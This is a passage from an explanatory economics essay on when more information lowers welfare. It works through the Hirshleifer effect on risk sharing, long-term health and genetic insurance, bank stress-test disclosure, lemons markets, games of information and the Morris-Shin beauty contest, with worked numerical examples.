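If people know that next year's crop is safe, the lucky ones share more than they would without the news, because next year's insurance is worth more to them. If they know that the government will take it, they have no reason to stay, so they share nothing. The extra 13 sacks in the good case do not make up for the loss of 31 in the bad one. A lucky person's expected utility is 12.5 with or without the announcement, but an unlucky person's falls from 8.3 to 6.6. Stoltenberg and Lepetyuk prove that welfare in this model is always higher when people know nothing about the policy than when they know it exactly.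 If people could commit before seeing their incomes, the announcement would make no difference.

They then apply the idea to a central bank that knows its inflation target a year ahead. Announcing the target helps firms that must set prices in advance, but it also disrupts risk sharing between households. In the model, fitted to American data, the harm from disclosure equals 18% of what people would gain from removing all economy-wide fluctuations, and it outweighs the benefit to firms at reasonable levels of risk aversion. This result relies on households sharing risk through schemes they can leave at any time but can never rejoin. It would not carry over to households whose main insurance is a tax-funded benefit.

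### When some people already know

Public information can offset some of the harm that private information does to these same schemes. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2017), in *Risk Sharing With Private and Public Information*, model small countries that insure one another against bad years and can withdraw at any time. Each country receives a public signal and a private signal about its income next year.

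A country that expects a good year is more tempted to withdraw, so the others must offer it better terms to stay. This gives a country with poor prospects a reason to pretend that they are good. To keep reports honest, the contract must provide less insurance. Better public signals reduce that loss, but they also have the usual Hirshleifer effect. Denderski and Stoltenberg prove that the benefit outweighs the Hirshleifer effect once private signals are precise enough, at least for contracts that depend only on current incomes and signals. Without private signals, better public signals reduce welfare.

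In data on 70 countries, Denderski and Stoltenberg find that countries with middling public statistics share less risk than those with poor or good ones. When they fit their model to the data, they attribute this pattern mainly to differences in how much information countries keep secret, and find that better public data would improve risk sharing in every group, including countries with poor statistics. Publishing what governments already know would help ten times as much as better forecasts from the International Monetary Fund. But they cannot observe secrecy directly and infer it from how much risk countries share, so their explanation of the pattern depends on the model being right.

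People may also fail to share risk because they disagree about it, like the rich and poor owners of Hatchondo's tree. In a simpler version of that model, the rich start out more pessimistic than the poor, and everyone sees the same signal. Suppose the chance of a high dividend is either 70% or 30%. The rich think the chance is 70% with probability 0.2 and the poor with probability 0.8, so the rich expect a high dividend with probability 38% and the poor with probability 62%. A favourable public signal that is right 80% of the time raises these figures to 50% and 68%, and one that is right 95% of the time raises them to 63% and 69%. Once they nearly agree, the rich can take on the remaining risk, although the price has already responded to the news.

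Hatchondo also discusses models in which some traders have inside information and the others trade less for fear of losing to them. Public news can then lead the uninformed traders to trade more. Hatchondo finds this plausible for company shares, where secrets can leak, but less so for contracts on interest rates or exchange rates.

If people can find something out for themselves, keeping it unpublished may not preserve the insurance. Andolfatto, Berentsen and Waller conclude that disclosure is desirable only to the extent that people can easily discover the information themselves. In the example of the farmers with good and poor land, a farmer who secretly tests the soil can accept the insurers' offer of a certain 50 sacks if the land is poor and go uninsured if it is good. Before the test, this plan is worth as much to the farmer as a certain 56.8 sacks. If tests are cheap, many farmers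 will do this and insurers will withdraw the offer, so it is better to publish the results. If tests are too expensive for farmers to buy, the offer survives only as long as nobody publishes the results.

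## What evidence is there that early information destroys insurance?

A clean test of the Hirshleifer effect would compare two groups facing the same risk. In one, everyone agrees on insurance before any news arrives. In the other, customers and insurers hear the news first. The researcher would then average welfare in each group over the people who got good news and those who got bad news, because the effect is a loss judged before anyone knows which they will get.

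To isolate the Hirshleifer effect, a study needs news that both insurers and customers hear. If only the customers hear it, adverse selection may explain any loss of insurance. The news should also have no other use, since a diagnosis that leads to better treatment may leave people better off even if it causes them to lose their insurance.

Tests of whether early information destroys insurance are hard to find because, outside a laboratory, who hears news early is rarely random. Most estimates come from models fitted to real data, and the best direct observations are of adverse selection.

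### Health insurance that lasts one year

People who buy health insurance a year at a time face reclassification risk, because an illness this year can raise next year's premium. Handel and colleagues estimated the cost of this risk from the records of an American employer with about 9,000 staff.

Handel and colleagues measured how much people dislike risk by studying the health plans that 2,023 of these employees chose over three years. The employer had just replaced its old plans and made everyone choose again, so the first choice did not simply reflect habit. The average employee was indifferent between taking and refusing an even bet to win $1,000 or lose $693.

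They then simulated a market in which everyone must buy a plan that covers either 90% or 60% of medical costs. If insurers are not allowed to base prices on health, healthy people choose the cheaper 60% plan, the 90% plan becomes more expensive, and eventually everyone has the 60% plan. This adverse selection costs a person with average risk aversion $619 a year.

If insurers can instead sort customers into four groups by health, more people buy the 90% plan, but their premiums depend on their group each year. At 25, before knowing how their health will develop, the same person would pay $3,082 a year until 65 to avoid this system. That is about half of average medical spending, even after allowing for the benefit of better cover. When insurers use 20 groups instead of four, the loss is almost three times as large.

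The premiums in another of their simulations, where insurers set prices by both age and health, show why the loss is so large. Among people aged 25 to 30, the 60% plan costs the healthiest quarter $126 a year and the sickest quarter $5,520. Among those aged 60 to 65, the premiums are $2,200 and $13,321.

These losses are for people whose income stays the same throughout life. Pricing by health also makes insurance cheaper for the young, who tend to be healthier and poorer. If people cannot borrow and their incomes rise with age, the loss falls to $1,821 a year for ordinary staff, and managers gain $886. The managers gain only because they can pay later in life, and the gain disappears if insurers can also price by age.

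The simulation meets much of the standard for a clean test. It measures adverse selection separately, and the researchers found no sign that employees knew much about their health beyond what their medical records showed. But the employees never faced the simulated prices. The researchers inferred attitudes to risk from a choice between deductibles of $250 to $1,200 and applied them to losses many times larger. Handel and colleagues warn that this can produce implausibly large figures when insurers sort customers finely.

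Nobody could have withheld most of this news, because people usually notice when they become ill. But the contract ends before the news arrives, so a longer contract might help. *Optimal Long-Term Health Insurance Contracts* (Ghili, Handel and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much it would help, using data on privately insured people under 65 in Utah. In the paper's model, the insurer commits to a contract from age 25 to 65, but the customer can leave at any time. Both learn about changes in the customer's health at the same time.

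Because customers can leave, they must pay for protection in advance. Suppose a healthy customer will cost an insurer $2,000 this year. Next year they have a one in ten chance of being ill and costing $12,000, and otherwise they will cost $2,000 again. If the insurer collects an extra $1,000 now, it can promise to charge $2,000 next year whether or not they fall ill. Customers who stay healthy then have no reason to leave, because no competitor can charge less than $2,000. But someone who is already ill must pay $12,000 this year and can hardly afford to pay extra in case their health gets worse.

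The table shows how much the best long-term contract would recover of the loss under one-year contracts. The loss is measured against full insurance for people who cannot borrow. The flat and rising incomes are net of expected medical costs.

| Health at 25 | Flat income | Rising income |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 99.4% | 95.1% |
| Worst | 29.1% | 7.6% |
| Not yet known | 43.4% | 7.5% |
| Not yet known, and the government insures health risks before 25 | 92.6% | 81.7% |

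Long contracts work well for people who are healthy when they sign. They protect much less against news that arrives before anyone can sign, which is the case Hirshleifer described. Government insurance for those early risks makes up most of the shortfall, and Ghili and colleagues estimate that it costs an average of $12,050 per person when incomes are flat and $7,070 when they rise.

These figures again come from a model, since Utah's insurers do not sell such contracts. Private health insurers in Germany do sell long-term contracts. Ghili and colleagues cite a study that applied their method there and found significant gains over one-year contracts sold at a uniform price.

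### Huntington's disease and long-term care

A genetic test can reveal a risk decades before any illness. Huntington's disease is an extreme example. It gradually destroys a person's ability to control movement and think, and no treatment can slow it. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and anyone who inherits it will develop the disease unless they die of something else first. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients need care for many years. A test that predicts the disease perfectly has existed since 1993.

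Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009), in the working-paper version of *Genetic Adverse Selection*, used a study of about 1,000 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington disease because a close relative had it. None had taken the genetic test when they enrolled, and about a tenth took it later. The researchers compared how many had long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing at home or in an institution.

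| Group | Chance of having the mutation | Share with long-term care insurance |
|---|---|---|
| General population | Almost 0 | 9.9% |
| At risk, not tested | About 50% | 24.8% |
| Tested, has the mutation | 100% | 49.2% |
| Tested, does not have it | 0 | 18.8% |

The figures for the two tested groups come from only 71 and 32 survey responses, some from the same person in different years. Oster and colleagues also had to infer the test results from later symptoms and from what people said about their own chances. After they adjusted for age, income and other differences, the gap between the two groups was only borderline statistically significant.

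The pattern nevertheless fits adverse selection. Insurers did not ask about genetic risk, so people with the mutation could buy insurance at the ordinary price. An average customer could expect to get back 82 cents for each dollar of premiums, whereas someone who knew they had the mutation could expect almost $4. Learning that they had the mutation therefore led people to buy more insurance, because insurers did not know they had it.

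The application forms provide some evidence of what happens when both the insurer and the applicant know about a diagnosis. Insurers used the forms to ask whether applicants had ever been diagnosed with Huntington's disease, and warned those who answered yes that they were unlikely to get cover. The same person could therefore buy insurance at the ordinary price before the diagnosis but probably could not buy any afterward. The Hirshleifer effect predicts this, but we cannot infer from a refusal how much welfare the person lost.

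Oster and colleagues also used a model with a single insurer to ask whether insurers should see test results. When people with a mutation like this make up less than about 2.5% of the market, the insurer sells to everyone at one price, and customers as a group do better if the results stay secret. Above that share, the insurer sells only to the high-risk group. Disclosure would then let everyone else buy insurance again without hurting the high-risk group, who already pay the full price of their risk.

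In 2009, Oster and colleagues estimated that the share would be only about 0.1% even if everyone who could take a relevant test took one. Their threshold is uncertain and rises to 5% under a different assumption about demand. To calculate it, they also assumed that people at risk of other diseases, such as Alzheimer's, would buy insurance the same way as those at risk of Huntington's.

### Rules on genetic results

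Governments disagree about whether insurers should be allowed to use genetic test results. *How Is the Trade-off between Adverse Selection and Discrimination Risk Affected ...* (Bardey, De Donder and Mantilla, 2019) sorts national rules for health insurance into four groups. The table shows this classification as of 2019.

| Rule | What insurers may do | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | Require a test and use the result | China, Japan, Korea, New Zealand, Russia, Singapore, South Africa, Spain |
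| Disclosure duty | Demand the results of past tests, but not require a new one | United Kingdom |
| Consent law | Use a result if the customer chooses to share it | Australia, the Netherlands, Switzerland |
| Strict prohibition | Not base any contract on genetic information | Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany (except for large life insurance policies), Ireland, Israel, Italy, Norway, Portugal |

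In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic test results to set premiums, but it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance.

Bardey and colleagues compare a disclosure duty with a consent law. Suppose half the population is genetically predisposed to some illness. These people have expected medical costs of 60 if they take a precaution that costs 4. Everyone else has expected medical costs of 20 and does not need the precaution. People who don't know their type take the precaution and pay an average premium of 40, so they spend 44 in total.

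Under a disclosure duty, someone who takes the test will spend either 20 or 64, an average of 42. This is 2 less than they would spend without the test, because low-risk people can skip the precaution. But a person with an income of 100 and logarithmic utility would still refuse a free test. Taking it would leave them with either 80 or 36, which they value the same as a certain 53.7, while refusing it leaves them with 56.

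Under consent law, people can hide a bad result and pay the same premium as those who never took the test. The test can then lower their premium but not raise it, so they would take it if it were free. However, people who hide bad results raise the shared premium. If half of the population takes the test, that premium rises from 40 to about 46.7. If everyone takes it, only high-risk people still pay the shared premium, which rises to 60. Each person then faces the same gamble between premiums of 20 and 60 as under disclosure duty.

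Bardey and colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory. Subjects chose between a certain payment, which represented not taking the test, and a lottery, which represented taking it. The researchers used their model to calculate the payments for four test costs and five levels of adverse selection. They did not mention health or insurance to the subjects.

Under disclosure duty, most subjects refused the lottery, even when the test was cheap. They accepted it much more often under consent law, especially when adverse selection raised the shared premium. When subjects compared the two rules, they were more likely to prefer consent law if the test was cheaper or there was less adverse selection.

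The disclosure-duty choices separate the premium risk from adverse selection, since the insurer in the model knows everything the customer knows. But the experiment had no insurers, so it shows only that people will give up a gamble for a certain payment. Participants could also avoid the news by refusing the test, which is not possible with a public announcement.

Some evidence from outside the laboratory is similar. Bardey and colleagues cite a study by Miller and Tucker of genetic testing for cancer risk in the United States, which found that state laws encourage testing when they let people control who else sees the results. But low demand for a test is weak evidence by itself. Only 5% to 10% of people at risk of Huntington's disease take the test, and Oster and colleagues attribute this largely to the lack of a cure and the fear of not being able to live with a bad result.

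### Can people restore the insurance themselves?

People who know their genetic risks could still agree to pool them. In the experiment in *Voluntary pooling of genetic risk* (2019), subjects chose between group insurance and a plan priced for their own risk. Part of each subject's risk was genetic and fixed, and they could reduce the rest through costly effort.

*Voluntary Pooling of Genetic Risk* reports that some subjects were willing to share the genetic part of their risk out of concern for others, but that little sharing occurred, whether or not the group plan also covered the part that effort could reduce. This suggests that goodwill does not restore much insurance once people know their risks. No group in the experiment could sign up before learning its risks, so the results cannot show how much insurance the information destroyed.

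A contract bought before a genetic test might work better. Marginal Revolution's *Genetic Insurance* (2024) describes a policy that would pay buyers enough to cover their future medical costs or higher premiums if the result were bad. For example, if one person in a hundred gets a result that will cost them $100,000, a fair price for the policy is $1,000. People could then take the test and use what they learned without risking their insurance.

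Such a policy insures against the news itself, as the two farmers could by betting on the forecast. But people must buy it before they know anything about their risk. The behaviour of people at risk of Huntington's disease suggests that those with an affected parent, or with a bad result from a secret test, would be the most eager to buy. Sellers would have to charge more to cover them, which would drive away other customers.

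### Published statistics and risk sharing between countries

Countries can also insure one another, for instance by investing abroad or by lending to countries that have a bad year. Denderski and Stoltenberg (2015), in *On Positive Value of Information in Risk Sharing*, compare industrial and developing countries and report that those with better economic statistics share more risk. We might expect the opposite if early information destroys this kind of insurance.

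They use grades from A to D that measure the quality of each country's data on national income. Of 39 industrial countries, 28 have an A or a B, compared with only 3 of 109 developing countries. They measure risk sharing as

1 − (variability of consumption ÷ variability of income)

This measure equals 1 if consumption never changes and 0 if it varies as much as income. Earlier studies estimated it at about 0.4 for industrial countries and 0.1 for developing ones. If income typically varies by 25%, consumption would vary by 15% in an industrial country and 22.5% in a developing one.

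This comparison provides little evidence about the Hirshleifer effect, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways, including how easily they can borrow and how much lenders trust them to repay.

Denderski and Stoltenberg explain the gap between the two groups with a model in which governments know more about their own prospects than they publish. When fitted to the two groups, the model implies that better public data do more good by reducing adverse selection than harm by destroying insurance.

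They fit the model by adjusting the accuracy of the secret information until predicted risk sharing matches the data. The table shows what happens when developing countries' public data goes from no better than a coin toss to as accurate as what their governments know.

| Assumption | Accuracy of secret information | Risk sharing before and after | Gain in consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries share risk only with one another | 0.81 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.78% |
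| All countries share risk | 0.98 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.88% |
| All countries share risk, and those that withdraw can save | 0.89 | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.83% |

Industrial countries would also gain from sharing risk with developing ones, by 0.10% without the option to save and 0.26% with it. The gain for developing countries hardly changes between the versions, but the estimated accuracy of their secret information, which the researchers never observe, ranges from 0.81 to 0.98. The results show that the Hirshleifer effect could exist and still be smaller than the benefit of openness, but the researchers do not measure either effect directly.

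### Should regulators reveal which banks are weak?

Public information might also prevent banks from sharing risk. A bank that unexpectedly runs short of cash can borrow from one that has plenty. If everyone learned in advance which banks were likely to run short, other banks might refuse to lend to them.

This matters for stress tests, in which regulators estimate how well each bank would withstand a severe crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires them in the United States, and economists and policymakers disagree about how much of the results to publish.

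Goldstein and Leitner (2018) built a model of this choice, which Cox, Davis and colleagues (2023) simplified for a laboratory experiment in *Stress tests and information disclosure*. In their version, a bank owns an asset with a basic value of $6, $9 or $13, each equally likely. The asset's final value is its basic value plus a random amount between −$5 and $5. The bank can sell the asset to outside buyers or keep it. It receives a $15 bonus, representing the benefit of avoiding financial trouble, if it sells the asset for more than $10 or keeps it and the final value is above $10.

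If buyers know nothing about the basic value, they offer the average, $9.33. No bank can get the bonus by selling at that price, so every bank keeps its asset and hopes for a good final value. If buyers know the exact value, a bank with a $13 asset can sell it and be sure of the bonus, but the others still have to keep theirs and hope for a good final value.

A regulator can do better by revealing only whether an asset is worth $6. Buyers then offer $11 for any other asset, the average of $9 and $13. Banks with $9 and $13 assets both accept, which guarantees them the bonus. The bank with a $13 asset gives up $2 on the sale but avoids a 20% chance of losing a $15 bonus.

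| What buyers learn | Chance of bonus with a $6 asset | With a $9 asset | With a $13 asset | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 80% | 43% |
| Whether it is worth $6 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Exact value | 10% | 40% | 100% | 50% |

Going from partial to full disclosure cuts the average chance of a bonus from 70% to 50% because banks with assets worth $9 and $13 can no longer share risk, which is the Hirshleifer effect. But no disclosure is even worse here, because the weakest banks bring the average asset value below $10. If the weakest banks' assets were worth $9 instead of $6, the average would be $10.33. Every bank could then sell and get the bonus with no disclosure, compared with 60% under full disclosure.

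Dang, Gorton, Holmström and Ordoñez (2017) argue more broadly, in Cox and colleagues' summary, that banks can sometimes provide safe and easily spent money only if they keep information about their loans secret. Suppose a bank's loans will be worth either $140 or $60, with equal odds, and a depositor will need $90 before the loans mature. If nobody knows which value is right, a new depositor can take over the claim for about $100. If the news comes out first, the claim may be worth only $60, too little to cover the $90 the original depositor needs.

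The case for disclosure is that it lets investors charge risky banks more, which gives banks a reason to take fewer risks. Secrecy removes that discipline and can also make lenders avoid every bank because they cannot tell which ones are sound. Cox and colleagues cite Goldstein and Leitner's point that lending between banks froze in the 2009 financial crisis and resumed only after some information about the banks' solvency came out. This is important evidence against complete secrecy, but governments were also supporting banks in other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the information.

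Models of disclosure differ about who gains. According to Cox and colleagues, Alvarez and Barlevy (2015) find that when disclosure makes it harder for banks to raise money from new shareholders, forcing banks to disclose helps only if trouble at one bank is likely enough to spread to others. *The dark side of stress tests* (2018) finds that disclosure lowers risk-adjusted expected profits at a sizeable share of banks, with larger losses at banks whose failure would threaten the whole system.

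Market reactions to stress tests would not settle whether early information destroys insurance. If share prices move when regulators publish the results, investors have learned something, but we would also need to know whether banks then share less risk. Even a fall in lending could be a benefit if it came from investors refusing to support reckless banks.

### Experiments with bank disclosure

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls what everyone knows. Cox and colleagues tested their version of Goldstein and Leitner's model in what was, to their knowledge, the first experiment on the Hirshleifer effect. Subjects traded repeatedly under different disclosure rules in groups of four, with one acting as a bank and three as buyers.

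Human buyers consistently bid too much. They gave too much weight to the random part of the asset's value, bidding more when it had been high the last time. Overbidding weakened the effect of the disclosure rules, as we would expect from the model. If buyers offer more than $10 for an asset worth $9.33 on average, every bank gets the bonus even under complete secrecy.

The researchers also ran sessions in which a computer bid exactly the expected value. Many subjects playing banks still made mistakes, often by focusing on the asset's expected value and neglecting the bonus. Even so, the model's recommended disclosure rule increased risk sharing by about as much as predicted.

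This experiment provides the most direct experimental evidence among these studies that too much disclosure can reduce risk sharing. But the bonus gives banks a reason to avoid risk, so the experiment does not measure how much people value insurance for its own sake. In some sessions, banks also knew more about their assets than buyers did, which could have caused adverse selection. The researchers varied how much buyers learned before trading, not whether the news came before or after a trade.

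Another laboratory study, *Bank instability interbank linkages and the role of disclosure*, looks at whether depositors keep their money in a bank. More precise disclosure helped strong banks but hurt weaker but solvent ones. Depositors also used news about one bank to judge others financially linked to it. These results matter for stress tests. But depositors who withdraw money after bad news may be avoiding a loss or joining a run, and either can happen without destroying insurance.

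A more direct experiment could use the two farmers' problem. Researchers would give pairs of subjects opposite risks, let half the pairs trade before a public forecast and half after it, and compare how much final payments varied in the two groups. Since both members of each pair would hear the same forecast and could not use it to produce more, neither adverse selection nor better planning could explain any difference.

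## How else can more information leave people worse off?

Early news harms the two farmers by destroying their insurance, but information can also do harm when there is nothing to insure. The theorem about a person deciding alone assumes that the person maximises expected utility and that nobody else reacts to what they learn. If either assumption fails, free information can have negative value.

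### A seller who knows too much

Suppose a used car is worth either 0 or 100 to its seller, with equal odds, and 20 more than that to the buyer. Both care only about their average gain, and they set a price that splits the gains from trade equally. If neither knows what the car is worth, its average value is 50 to the seller and 70 to the buyer. It sells for 60, and each gains 10 on average.

Now suppose the seller has inspected the car and the buyer knows this. A seller with a good car won't take less than 100. The buyer won't pay that much, because sellers with bad cars would accept that price too, and the average car is worth only 70 to the buyer. So only bad cars sell, for 10, and the seller's average gain falls to 5.

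If the seller inspects the car in secret, the price stays at 60. The seller sells a bad car for a gain of 60 and keeps a good one, so the average gain is 30.

| Who knows what the car is worth | What sells | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Either car, for 60 | 10 | 10 |
| The seller, and the buyer is aware of it | The bad car, for 10 | 5 | 5 |
| The seller, in secret | The bad car, for 60 | 30 | −20 |
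| Both | The bad car for 10, the good car for 110 | 10 | 10 |

The same knowledge raises the seller's gain by 20 if the inspection is secret but lowers it by 5 if the buyer knows about it. The seller loses only because the buyer then no longer trusts an offer to sell.

Refusing to inspect helps the seller only if the buyer can see the refusal. If inspections cost nothing and are easy to hide, the buyer will assume the seller has made one, because inspecting would be profitable at a price of 60. The price of 60 can hold if a secret inspection costs more than 20, because the seller would then rather sell without inspecting.

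Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that economists usually demonstrate this kind of harm by comparing the equilibria of two different games. The first two rows of the table are an example, because the buyer's knowledge differs between them as well as the seller's. Neyman puts both cases inside one larger game, where players may be unsure what others know, and proves that if only one player receives finer information, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

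For example, suppose the buyer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the seller has inspected the car. An uninformed seller will accept anything above 50. The buyer would pay up to about 67, allowing for the risk that an informed seller is getting rid of a bad car. If they trade at the midpoint of about 59, an uninformed seller gains about 9 on average and an informed seller gains about 29. The informed seller cannot do worse than the uninformed one, because she can always do the same thing at the same price.

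Neyman's theorem is consistent with the table, because an open inspection changes the buyer's information too. But the theorem is little help to a seller who cannot hide the inspection. Even in the larger game, an honest, uninformed seller loses about 1 because the buyer is suspicious.

It therefore matters a great deal whether players can see how much their rivals have learned. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, study games in which they cannot. These include price competition where each firm wants to charge more when the others do. Under their assumptions, a better signal always benefits the firm that gets it, because it helps predict both demand and rivals' prices. If the signals also improve at an increasing rate, every firm wants either the best signal available or the worst, much like the forecaster who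 bought certainty or nothing.

Seeing what a rival has done can be harmful in the same way as inspecting the car. Bertschinger, Jost and colleagues (2014) mention games in which moving first is an advantage. Suppose two firms with no costs sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own, the first makes 6 units and earns 18, while the second's best response is to make 3 units and earn 9. If the second firm looked in secret, the first would still make 4 units and the second would lose nothing.

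An outsider can also profit from such situations. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, consider a "maven" who does not play a game but knows something that matters to its players. They derive the value of the maven's information from the outcomes the maven can bring about by choosing what to tell the players. They count an outcome only if it is the only equilibrium of the resulting game, meaning the only set of choices that no player would want to change alone.

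In the car sale, the maven could be a mechanic. The seller would pay up to 20 to get a report in secret, and up to 5 to avoid being given one in front of the buyer. The mechanic can therefore earn money from a report that creates no joint gain for the buyer and seller.

### How much the players' interests conflict

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that information in a game can help everyone, only the player who receives it, only a player who does not, or nobody. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021), in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, describe a card game from Bassan and colleagues. A card is red or black with equal odds. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and then player 2 guesses. Each gets $2 if they name the same colour; otherwise, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

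When neither player has seen the card, player 2 does best to disagree with player 1, because an even chance of $6 is better than a sure $2. Each player then expects $3. When both have seen the card, disagreeing means being wrong, so both name the true colour and get $2 each.

| Who sees the card | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Only player 1, and player 2 is aware of it | $2 | $2 |
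| Only player 1, in secret | $6 | $0 |
| Only player 2 | $1 | $4 |

In the third row, player 2 copies player 1's guess because it is probably right. Player 1 would therefore pay to avoid looking at the card openly, but would pay three times that amount to look at it secretly.

The players' conflicting interests make this possible. In *Positive value of information*, Scarsini, Bassan and colleagues (2003) study games in which one combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. An example is two friends who both want to meet at whichever café is open. In these games the best combination is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives anyone more. The card game has no such combination, because player 1 can get $6 only if player 2 gets nothing. They also prove a partial converse. Whenever the possible payoffs allow such conflict, there is a game with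 those payoffs in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information.

In a zero-sum game, however, a player cannot be hurt by their own information. One player wins exactly what the other loses, and each has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does. A player who learns more can still use that strategy and have the same guarantee, even if the opponent knows what they have learned. Bassan and colleagues add that this holds only if the players share the same beliefs.

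The protection does not extend to public information. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives an example in which two players each choose A or B at the same time. Player 2 pays player 1 a dollar if both choose A, or if both choose B and the state is 2. States 1 and 2 are equally likely. Player 1 wins an average of 33 cents when neither player knows the state and 50 cents when player 1 alone knows it. When both know it, player 1's average falls to 25 cents, because player 2 can avoid paying in state 1 by choosing B.

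### When everyone relies on the same announcement

Public information can also harm people who would all like to be right, if they care too much about what others will do. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers pick. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turn this into a model. Each person i chooses a number aᵢ and receives

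−(1 − r)(aᵢ − s)² − r(Lᵢ − L̄)

Here s is the state, which may be any number, and Lᵢ is the average squared distance between person i's choice and everyone else's. L̄ is the average of Lᵢ over the population, and r, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much people care about being close to others. In the second term, some people gain what others lose, so it cancels out in the total, and social welfare depends only on how close people's choices are to s.

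Everyone sees the same public signal y, and each person i also sees a private signal xᵢ. Each signal equals s plus a normally distributed error, and its precision is one divided by the variance of that error. Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of each private signal.

A person's best choice is (1 − r) times their estimate of s plus r times their estimate of the average choice. In estimating s, they should give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β), which is one half if the two signals are equally precise. They should give it more weight in estimating other people's views, because others have seen it too. With equal precision, the weight is 3/4 in an estimate of what others think s is, and 7/8 in an estimate of what others think others think s is.

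To find the equilibrium, suppose everyone gives their private signal a weight of κ and the public signal the rest. Person i then expects an average choice of κ times their estimate of s plus (1 − κ)y. Putting this into the rule for the best choice gives xᵢ a weight of

(1 − r + rκ)β/(α + β)

In equilibrium this must equal κ, so κ = (1 − r)β/(α + (1 − r)β). The public signal gets the remaining weight, α/(α + (1 − r)β), which is more than its precision warrants. The average squared error is

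(α + (1 − r)²β)/(α + (1 − r)β)²

The table shows the result for r = 3/4 and β = 1.

| Public precision α | Weight on public signal | Weight that minimises the error | Average squared error | Smallest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

A vague public announcement raises the average error by a third, because people follow it and neglect their own better information. Everyone shares the announcement's error, whereas private errors differ from person to person. This happens even though everyone is rational and nobody has lost any insurance.

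Morris and Shin find that greater public precision lowers welfare exactly when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

More precise public signals can lower welfare only if r is above 1/2, so that people care more about one another's choices than about the state. More precise private signals always raise welfare, and so do more precise public signals if people have no private information.

Many readers took this as a warning against central banks disclosing too much, but Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article, argues that the model supports the opposite conclusion. The right-hand side of the condition is at most 1/8, which it reaches at r = 3/4. A more precise public signal can therefore do harm only if the variance of its error is more than eight times that of the private signal. Svensson thinks this very unlikely, since central banks spend far more on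 analysing the economy than any private forecaster, and cites evidence that the Federal Reserve's forecasts are more accurate than private ones. If the two signals are equally precise, people are better off than with no public signal.

In their reply, *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris, Shin and Tong accept these conclusions but point out that a public signal is better than none only if its precision is at least (2r − 1)β, or 0.9β when r is 0.95. They also question the assumption that private and public errors are unrelated, because a mistaken view that has spread through the market may affect the central bank's sources too.

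In their example, two people with r = 1/2 have private signals that partly share an error, and one of the bank's two sources contains the same error. The bank could publish its best estimate from both sources or the unaffected source alone. When the two sources are equally precise, the best estimate has half the error variance of the unaffected source. Yet publishing it leaves people with an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 0.35 if the bank publishes only the unaffected source. This happens because the best estimate contains some of the error already in people's private signals, which the unaffected source helps correct.

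Svensson thinks it more sensible to assume that the affected source contains only half as much of the shared error, which is what would happen if the bank averaged the private signals. Publishing the best estimate then cuts people's average squared error to 0.2. The case for disclosing less therefore depends on how much the bank shares the market's errors, which the model does not specify.

### When is coordination worth having?

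The beauty contest also assumes that society gains nothing when people make similar choices. Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, show how much the model's welfare result depends on this assumption. They compare how strongly people coordinate in equilibrium with how strongly they would coordinate if they used their information in the way best for everyone.

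In one of their examples, people benefit from being close to each other. Suppose each person receives −(1 − r)(aᵢ − s)² − r(aᵢ − ā)², where ā is the average choice. Everyone behaves exactly as in Morris and Shin's model, but the average loss is now

(1 − r)/(α + (1 − r)β)

which always falls as public precision rises. With r = 3/4 and β = 1, a public signal with a precision of 1/8 cuts the loss from 1 to 0.67, although in the beauty contest the same signal raised the average error from 1 to 1.33. We therefore cannot tell from people's strong reaction to an announcement that the announcement did harm.

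Angeletos and Pavan separate information's effect on accuracy, which is how close people's forecasts are to the truth, from its effect on commonality, which is how far people share forecast errors. Public and private information both raise accuracy, but public information raises commonality and private information lowers it. If people would make the best choices when fully informed, greater accuracy always helps, so information can do harm only through commonality. This harm arises in the beauty contest because people coordinate too much.

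People can also coordinate too little. When one firm's investment makes another's more profitable, each firm ignores the benefit its investment brings to others, and better public information raises welfare even if it makes investment more volatile. Many models of the whole economy likewise treat differences between firms' prices as harmful, which favours openness by central banks.

More accurate information can do harm if people would make the wrong choices even when fully informed. For example, suppose the most profitable output for a firm is 0 or 2, with equal odds, while the best output for society is always 1. A firm that does not know which is more profitable might choose 1, but an informed firm will choose 0 or 2. Angeletos and Pavan argue that central banks may therefore have reason for "constructive ambiguity" about shocks that widen the gap between private and social interests,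 such as changes in firms' market power.

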